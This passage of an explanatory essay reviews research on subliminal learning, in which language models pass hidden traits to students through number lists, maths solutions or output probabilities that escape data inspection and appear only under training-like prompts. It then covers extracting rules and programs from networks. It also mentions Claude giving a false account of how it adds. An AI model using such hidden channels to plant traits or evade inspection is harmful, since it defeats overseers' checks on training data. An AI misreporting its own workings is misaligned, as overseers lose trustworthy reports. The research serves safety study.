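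This is hard to use as a safeguard because it requires knowing what to remove. Kitkana and Arora calculated the shared part from labelled digits, but a developer who doesn't suspect a trait has no labelled examples of it. A milder method, which at first keeps the student's outputs close to the untrained network's, reduced accuracy only from 55 to 49 per cent.

### How numbers can carry an animal

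The derivation does not explain which features of a number list transmit a preference for owls. One proposal is that the teacher's instruction acts like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues for this explanation in language models but finds that it fails for the digit classifier. When the researchers let a student change only the constants that its units add to their sums, its accuracy stayed close to chance. Subliminal learning may therefore work differently in language models and in the digit classifier.

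Another idea is that training leaves accidental links between unrelated things, such as owls and certain numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested this by adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Transfer became much stronger, though the noise should have weakened it if it relied on meaningful links. The researchers concluded that accidental links play a key role, but did not claim they were the only cause.

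The signal may also be concentrated in a few places in the text. A student without the trait would usually predict the same next number as its teacher, but at some positions, which researchers call divergence tokens, the trait leads the teacher to choose a different one. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice tests passed to students in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In the model the researchers studied most closely, ignoring the divergence tokens during training cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, too small to distinguish from noise.

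### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a common shortcut for training large models. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps an original table of weights *W*₀ fixed and trains a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. The rank, *r*, is the width of *B* and the height of *A*, and *α* scales the correction. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

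Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists at each of several ranks. When the teacher preferred cats, the student mentioned cats in 39 per cent of its answers at rank 8, but in only about 11 per cent at ranks 2 and 64, close to the 9.5 per cent before training. For owls, the rate peaked at 21 per cent, at rank 64. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

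In July, Feng (2026) challenged this with the same model in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng tuned the rate for each rank, low ranks also transferred the trait. At rank 256, and when all the weights were trained, 10,000 examples were not enough at any learning rate, but with up to a million examples, full training worked too. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times had less effect than using 25,800 different ones twice, so the student needed variety and not just more steps.

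The two studies report the same result with 10,000 examples and full training. They differ on whether this result shows that the effect is specific to LoRA. Feng's results show that it isn't, although LoRA does make the trait easier to pick up from a small dataset. The reason is unclear, and in a different set-up, where students learned from pairs of better and worse answers, Feng found that higher LoRA ranks transferred more in two of three tests.

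### Must teacher and student share a start?

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that another supposed requirement is unnecessary. The study used small Pythia and OLMo models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Different versions of these models share some parts of their history but not others. The released Pythia models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights did not, so the researchers had to retrain two of them.

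One experiment compared students trained on number lists from teachers that preferred a certain animal with control students whose teachers had no preference. A run counted as a clear success if the student gave that animal a higher probability than every control did.

| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
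| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

These successes were far more common than chance would explain. Transfer can therefore occur without the same starting weights, though sharing them made it much stronger in Pythia and mattered less in OLMo. These results don't contradict the shared-start proof, which never ruled out other routes to transfer. They do suggest that using a different base model doesn't guarantee safety. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, which is further evidence against the LoRA explanation.

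The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so practical distillation might show smaller effects. If accidental links in one model's weights carried the whole signal, it is hard to see why a model with different weights would respond. Perhaps models trained on similar text form some of the same links, but nobody has shown this.

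Tang and colleagues also trained students on a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, using ordinary text that the students had written. The trait passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same one. This transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities include those for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. When the researchers limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 animal names, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained in one direction between two sizes of Pythia.

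Other studies have found transfer between model families through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed on a favourable view of Stalin or Ronald Reagan. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that such transfer is possible when the questions cover a broad range of topics. Prose can contain faint hints that any model would pick up, so these cases are weaker evidence of a hidden signal than number lists are.

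### Students that learn a neighbouring trait

All these studies asked whether the student acquired the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, asked what else changed. They trained a student for each of 30 traits, such as 30 favourite colours, and measured how its probability of giving each of the 30 answers had changed:

transfer from *z* to *z*′ = average of log(*p*_after(*z*′) / *p*_before(*z*′))

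Here *z* is the teacher's trait, *z*′ is a possible answer, and the average is over ten questions. If the probability of "green" rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the transfer is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3.

A teacher that loved emerald raised "green" more than "emerald" in its student. With a vermilion teacher, "red" gained 10.9 compared with a control student, while "vermilion" gained only 0.16. Across 30 settings with 30 teachers each, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait in 678 of 900 cases. Part of this came from changes that had little to do with the teacher. Early in training on number lists, "blue", the model's usual favourite, became less likely with 29 of 30 teachers. But after Zhao and Zhong subtracted such general shifts, transfer was still stronger between related traits than unrelated ones in every setting.

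Their experiments used rank-8 LoRA and gave teacher and student the same starting weights, so they can't settle either dispute, but they do show that the choice of measure matters. Nief and colleagues counted how often an animal appeared in Llama 3.1's answers and found almost no transfer, whereas Zhao and Zhong measured probabilities in the same model and found clear patterns. When an answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, its natural log rises by 2.3, but hardly anyone would notice the change in a few hundred replies. Feng saw this happen during training, when the model's probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps before the word began to appear in its answers.

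### What inspection of the data can miss

An inspector would learn nothing about owls from reading the number lists one at a time, but might from statistics over the whole dataset. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws that matched how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists. In Pythia, these lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer, and an inspector could in principle find such a signal by counting. In OLMo, they produced only 5 to 36 per cent, and Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its lists removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. In those two models, much of the signal must lie in the order of the numbers or how they relate to the prompt, where it is harder to find.

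An inspector also has reason to worry about smaller datasets when the student receives the teacher's probabilities and not just its generated text. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that experiments with generated text usually need tens of thousands of examples. When students saw the teacher's probabilities, a few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, gave about 90 per cent of the transfer that Tang and colleagues got from 20,000. Probabilities can also reveal examples the teacher has memorised. Zhao and Zhong cite work by Behrens and Zdeborová showing that distillation can pass these on to a student that never saw them.

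A teacher can pass on its preferences even when it writes out readable steps. In one of Zhao and Zhong's settings, teachers that had preferences for particular animals wrote out solutions to school maths problems, and the students' preferences still shifted towards related animals. A teacher could work out 12 × 34 by writing 48, 360 and 408, and a reader who checked every line would find a correct multiplication and no mention of animals. But small choices of wording in a solution can still reflect the teacher's other habits.

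Testing the finished student can also miss a trait, because the trait may appear only in conditions like those used in training. Nief and colleagues trained their owl student with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which gives the model's name and maker. At rank 64, the student mentioned owls in 21 per cent of its answers when the test included that instruction. Without it, the figure was 1 per cent, about the same as before training.

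## Can an explicit procedure be recovered from a skill and taught?

A student network trained on a teacher network's outputs is usually as hard to read as its teacher, but the student doesn't have to be a network. In rule extraction, researchers derive a readable program, rule set or decision tree from a trained network, so that people can check it, correct it or learn from it. Some methods derive rules directly from the network's weights. Others fit a readable model to the network's answers to many inputs, without using the weights.

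### From rules to weights and back

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) used their system, KBANN, to turn a set of explicit rules into a neural network. The rules could be incomplete or partly wrong. Ordinary training then adjusted the network's weights to fit examples, and an extraction method turned the trained network back into rules. Towell and Shavlik tested this process on two molecular biology problems in which the network had to classify stretches of DNA.

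Binary addition is a simpler example. Each column adds one bit from each number and the carry from the column to its right, and it produces a new carry if at least two of these three are 1. Suppose someone forgets the incoming carry and writes the rule "IF both bits are 1, THEN carry". KBANN creates a unit for the new carry, with strong connections from the two bits and weak ones from other inputs, including the incoming carry. Training can then strengthen the connection from the incoming carry, because in some examples the new carry depends on it.

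The unit's activation is

1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × (Σ *wᵢaᵢ* − *b*)))

where the *a*'s are the incoming activations, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is a threshold called the bias, and *s* sets how sharply the unit switches on when the weighted sum passes the bias. After training, the three relevant weights might be 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, with a bias of 3 and a leftover weight of 0.1 from an irrelevant input. Any two of the relevant inputs then take the sum past 3, but one alone does not.

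Earlier extraction methods searched for every set of inputs that is enough to exceed the bias. In this example they would find three rules, one for each pair of inputs, but 252 for a unit that needs any five of ten inputs. Towell and Shavlik's version of this search limited the number of rules but still produced about 300 for each DNA problem.

Their new method looks for rules of the form "IF at least M of these N conditions are true". It groups connections with similar weights and gives each group its average weight, which is 2.0 here. It drops groups that make no difference, such as the one with a weight of 0.1. It then retrains the biases with a larger *s*, so that units are almost fully on or off. When two of the three inputs are on, the sum exceeds the bias by 1, which gives an activation of 0.73 if *s* is 1 and 0.99 if *s* is 5. The finished rule is "IF at least 2 of {first bit, second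 bit, incoming carry} are 1, THEN carry", which includes the condition the author of the original rule forgot.

On the DNA problems, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from, and at least as accurate as rules from programs that revise rules directly. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, also extracted rules for new features that a network had built during training.

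The method works because the network starts out with labelled units, which a network trained from random weights lacks. Towell and Shavlik assumed that a unit created for "carry" still means "carry" after training, and they found that such meanings were usually stable. Dropping small weights can cause errors. One weight of 0.1 is harmless, but forty of them add up to 4, which is more than the bias in the example.

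### Asking the network instead

In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as a learning problem in which the network can supply the answer for any input. Their *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* developed the idea further with TREPAN, a program that builds decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions.

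A program that learns a tree directly from data runs short of examples as the tree grows, because each question splits them into smaller groups. TREPAN can make more examples. If a branch covers patients over 60 with high blood pressure, TREPAN generates random patients who fit that description and records the network's diagnosis for each. It considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a question, which can be whether at least M of N conditions are true.

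To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN gives each one the score

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that end up in the branch and fidelity is measured on those cases alone. A branch with 60 per cent of the cases and 95 per cent fidelity scores 0.03. One with 20 per cent of the cases and 70 per cent fidelity scores 0.06, so TREPAN extends it first. It stops extending a branch when nearly all the cases there get the same answer, and stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

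Craven and Shavlik compared these trees with trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data. The promoters in the table are stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene.

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | TREPAN's fidelity | Questions (C4.5 / TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
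| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

The trees TREPAN copied from the network were better than trees learned from the original data on every task, although the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees also had fewer questions, but each question was more complicated, and the two kinds of tree used a similar number of symbols on most tasks.

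The promoter tree predicts the network's mistakes poorly. The two disagreed on 14.3 per cent of cases, and because there were only two possible answers, one of them was right each time. Their accuracies imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in almost 6 per cent of all cases. Since the network was wrong in only 9.4 per cent, the tree avoided more than half of the network's errors, but it also made errors that the network did not.

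A larger tree can match a network more closely, but it is harder to read. Some tasks require a large tree even though a short procedure exists. A person can find the parity of 12 bits by tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A tree that tests one bit at a time must contain 4,095 tests, because changing any bit changes the answer.

### Programs from small networks

Unlike a tree, a program can repeat a step. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted Python programs from small recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and update a set of activations, called the hidden state, after each item. The researchers' method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly on test data. This network's weights usually look random, so MIPS converts them to a simpler set that gives the same answers.

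MIPS then looks for a pattern in the hidden states. In a network that added binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the answer digit and the carry. Hidden states can also represent whole numbers on a stretched and shifted scale. For example, multiplying 1, 2, 4 and 5 by 1.5 and then adding 0.2 gives the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7.

With the hidden states converted to bits or whole numbers, MIPS can describe the network as a lookup table and search for short formulas that reproduce it. For addition, where *p* and *q* are the two bits and *r* is the incoming carry, it found:

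- Answer digit: 1 if *p* + *q* + *r* is odd, otherwise 0
- New carry: 1 if *p* + *q* + *r* is more than 1, otherwise 0

The program uses the school method of addition, but in binary. Michaud and colleagues also used software to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still make mistakes on inputs unlike those in its tests.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 by writing programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Language models have become much better at programming since then. The failures of MIPS are more informative, because the researchers had excluded any task that the networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, which use the same method with more possible digits. It recovered running totals modulo 3 but not modulo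 4 to 8.

The method failed on some networks because their hidden states were too noisy, and a few wrong entries in the lookup table were enough to keep it from finding a formula. It failed on others because they stored information as continuous quantities rather than in separate clusters. The method also scales badly because it matches clusters to bits by trying every possible assignment, of which there are 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

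A correct program can still be hard to read. MIPS's first program for summing the last five numbers in a list was full of constants such as 198 and 483. When the researchers included the step that simplifies the weights, MIPS produced a program that stores five numbers and adds them.

### Programs for parts of a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, applied the idea to larger networks, one attention head at a time. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 some texts and the head's strongest connections between tokens. Claude then wrote a Python program to predict the head's attention from the text alone, and revised it once after seeing the program's errors. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

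They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention:

overlap = Σ min(*A*, *Â*) / Σ max(*A*, *Â*)

Here *A* is the head's attention from one token to another and *Â* is the program's prediction. If a head gives 0.7 of its attention to one token and 0.3 to another, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54 per cent. With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69 per cent in GPT-2 and 79 per cent in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The best program for a head was almost always one that Claude had written for a different head (96 per cent of the time in GPT-2).

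The researchers also replaced the heads' own attention in the models with the programs. Across three models, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent. Programs of the wrong type raised it by over 1,000 per cent when they replaced only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads.

But the researchers replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of these do little. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token, which a one-line program can predict. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of them were gone. A program also describes only which tokens a head attends to, while the head's own weights still determine what information it moves. Recovering a procedure for multiplication would take much more than this.

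### When extraction is cheaper than learning

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asked when it costs less to get a readable model from a trained network than to learn one from data. In his definition, the extraction method receives some random inputs and the trained model *f*, including its weights. It must find a readable model *g* for which

*P*(*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

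and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If *ε* is 0.01, the fidelity has to be at least 99 per cent. Someone who learns from data gets only the inputs and the right answers. Extraction can never be harder than this, because anyone who has the model can run it to get the answers.

Recovering a procedure from a trained network can be much easier than learning it from examples. Learning the parity of 12 secret bits out of 25 from examples means searching among millions of possible selections, but if a network already computes the parity, 26 runs are enough to identify the bits. We run it once on any string, then once more for each bit with only that bit flipped, and the answer changes only when the flipped bit is one of the 12. For functions in general that depend on *k* of *d* inputs, computer scientists conjecture that learning from noisy data takes about *dᵏ* operations. The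 number of runs needed to extract the function from a network grows with 2ᵏ but only with the logarithm of *d*. However, someone has to train the network first, which requires the long search.

Running the network is not always enough. Finding a small decision tree this way remains a hard problem even if the network computes one exactly. Boix-Adserà therefore also used the network's activations. Each point in a tree corresponds to a list of conditions, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 8 is 0". He assumed that for every such list *S* in the tree, some weighted sum of the activations *φ*(*x*) shows whether the conditions hold:

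*w*_S · *φ*(*x*) = 1 if every condition in *S* is true, otherwise 0

His algorithm starts with single conditions and uses linear probes to test which ones the activations represent in this way. It adds one more condition only to those that pass, tests the resulting lists, and repeats. It then assembles the best tree it can from the lists that passed. He proved that when all inputs are equally likely, the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For other input distributions, it can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

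He tried this on networks that had learned random trees over 100 bits. For trees five questions deep, there are about 2.5 billion possible lists of conditions. With 539,000 probes, about 0.02 per cent of that number, the algorithm recovered trees that were right on 97 per cent of inputs in one of five cases and on practically all inputs in the other four. With 8,000 probes, the trees were right on 69 to 81 per cent of inputs.

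These networks had learned small trees because Boix-Adserà trained them on small trees, and his theorem gives no guarantee for a network that computes something else. The guarantee also covers only the answers, not whether the network itself works through the tree's questions. Checking that would require a different test, such as swapping intermediate values.

The theory also covers how many inputs extraction needs, leaving aside computing time. If readable models can match the networks as closely as we like, the number is proportional to log(1/*δ*)/*ε*, however complicated the models are. For 99 per cent fidelity (*ε* = 0.01) and a 5 per cent risk of failure (*δ* = 0.05), this is about 300 times a constant. If the readable models can only approximate the networks, finding the best approximation may take far more inputs.

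### Chess concepts for grandmasters

When the student is a person, the recovered procedure has to match the network's answers and also be something the person can learn. Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. *Who shrinks the feature when neither expert nor learner can*, a web essay about teaching, outlines their method. The researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for concept vectors, directions that distinguish positions with some feature from positions without it. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it and it was absent from human play. They then chose positions that illustrated each remaining concept, and four grandmasters studied these as puzzles.

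The first filter assumes that people and an AI student can learn the same concepts, but the AI may easily learn a concept that no person can follow, or fail to learn one that a person would see at once. Four players are also too few for firm conclusions. If each had an even chance of doing better on a second test for a reason unrelated to the teaching, such as familiarity with the format, all four would improve one time in 16. And since grandmasters are among the best-prepared chess students, their results would be weak evidence of what an ordinary club player could learn.

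The grandmasters also received examples rather than rules. A player who learns from the puzzles may choose better moves without being able to explain why. In that case, an opaque skill has passed from a machine to a person, and nobody has an explicit procedure for it.

Choosing examples carefully can still help. The same essay describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2018), in which an algorithm selected images and explanations to teach people a visual classification task. People taught this way classified new images more accurately than people who had trained on random images or at their own pace. The best examples for teaching tend to be unusually clear. Because difficult cases are left out, learners may struggle with them later.

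### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether people learn from rules that a machine has discovered. Their program learned to win at noughts and crosses and stored its strategy as explicit rules, so they did not have to extract anything from a network. Because most people know the game, they disguised it. In the Island Game, nine territories lie on three islands and contain various resources, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A "pair" is two-thirds of a winning set, with the last territory still free. The program's rules were roughly these:

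- To win in one move, take the territory that completes a set.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that after your opponent blocks it you can use the rule for winning in two.

Participants answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards. During training, everyone saw the right moves, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures based on the rules. The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. The explanations made no clear difference to winning in one move. People who received them did better at winning in two moves (*p* = 0.028) but got worse at winning in three (*p* = 0.005). Correcting for testing three kinds of question lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets it.

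Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window", meaning that it is simple enough to learn and that applying it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move fails the second condition, because a player who follows it still has to look for the winning move.

To measure how hard a rule is to learn, they counted the possible rules of the same length that a learner might have to consider:

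*mⁿ* × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

Here *n* is the number of clauses in the rule, *m* is the number of templates for a clause, *p* is the number of basic concepts and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a clause. The researchers used *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, so each clause multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Four clauses give about a million, and the seven clauses of the rule for winning in three give about 34 billion. From participants' written answers, the researchers estimated that the online group could handle two clauses and that a group of university students could handle four.

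The explanation is plausible, but the researchers estimated these limits from the same experiments they used the limits to explain. They also found no consistent effect in three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, and the student group was too small to support a firm conclusion. Still, the harmful effect shows that a rule can be correct, explicit and short enough to print on a screen, and yet leave people worse off than if they had worked things out for themselves.

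### What people leave out

Human teachers, by contrast, tend to explain too little. Designers of training courses use interviews and observation, a method called cognitive task analysis, to recover steps that experts carry out but don't mention when they teach.

The Island Game gives some idea of how much of a procedure people can leave out when they explain it. Ai and colleagues asked some participants to explain the strategy behind moves they had made. They rated an explanation as high quality if it was clear and covered every part of the rule in the right order. Of the 102 explanations for winning in two moves, 13 met this standard. None of the 86 explanations for winning in three moves did, although people had chosen the right move in 49 of those cases. The gap between explaining and playing was probably larger than these figures suggest, because the researchers deliberately asked about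 moves that people got wrong or hesitated over. The participants were also beginners. Experts know more of the relevant concepts, but their steps are more automatic, like those of the golfers who remembered little of the putt they had just made.

Sometimes an outsider can supply what the expert leaves out. *Who shrinks the feature when neither expert nor learner can* cites people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex but cannot say how. The researcher Biederman identified a visual cue that separates males from females, and novices could use it almost at once. He found a simple rule that agrees with the experts' decisions, roughly as TREPAN does for a network, and he could do so because such a rule existed.

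### Should people have to explain their judgement?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Limits to Legibility* that asking people to explain judgements that come from an opaque skill can do harm. He compares people to AlphaGo. We could inspect the sequences of moves it had searched, but not see why its network rated a position as promising. We could modify AlphaGo to show a few sequences that supported the network's preferred move. These might convince us, but they would give only a superficial idea of why the network preferred it.

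Kulveit thinks people often do the same. One process in the mind reaches a conclusion, and another then produces an argument for it. If someone refutes the argument, the person usually keeps the conclusion, because it never depended on the argument. He expects strong pressure to explain to make people invent more reasons, and to make experts choose what they can justify over what they think is best, as a Go master would if she played only moves she could defend in words. He also expects some people to give up a sound judgement because someone refuted their weak argument for it.

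In one of Kulveit's examples, a person doubts that a certain productivity system would help an acquaintance. Pressed for a reason, she might cite some studies she saw on Twitter, then back down when told they are weak. Kulveit would prefer her to say that she can't explain the feeling, that it comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and that similar feelings have proved right more than half the time. Her listener can then decide how far to trust her without hearing a made-up reason.

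The essay offers examples and an analogy but no experiments. Claude's false account of how it adds is evidence that the problem is real. But experience and a success rate can be weak substitutes for reasons. "More than half the time" means little unless we know how often a guess would have been right. A good record also supports a judgement only in situations like the earlier ones, whereas an explicit rule can let us predict where it will fail. OpenAI's researchers used such a rule to predict that their sparse model would get long nested lists wrong. And a person who never has to give reasons can pass off a prejudice or a bluff as experience.

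Kulveit himself thinks that society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. Explanations do the least harm when people treat them as claims to test. If a doctor says that she worries about dark, irregular patches of skin, a colleague can apply that rule to a hundred new patients and count how often it matches her decisions. The rate of agreement is the fidelity of her explanation, which Craven and Shavlik measured in the same way for a tree. If it is low, the colleague has reason to distrust the explanation but not yet the doctor, because her decisions may still be better than her rule.

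A record of past results can show whose judgement to trust only if someone can eventually find out who was right. Kulveit's hardest example is the disagreement among leading AI safety researchers, which he attributes partly to judgement they cannot put into words. He compares a newcomer to a Go novice who watches two grandmasters disagree about a position and cannot have them play it out. The newcomer has no record of past results and has to rely on the researchers' arguments, even if those arguments are not what convinced the researchers.
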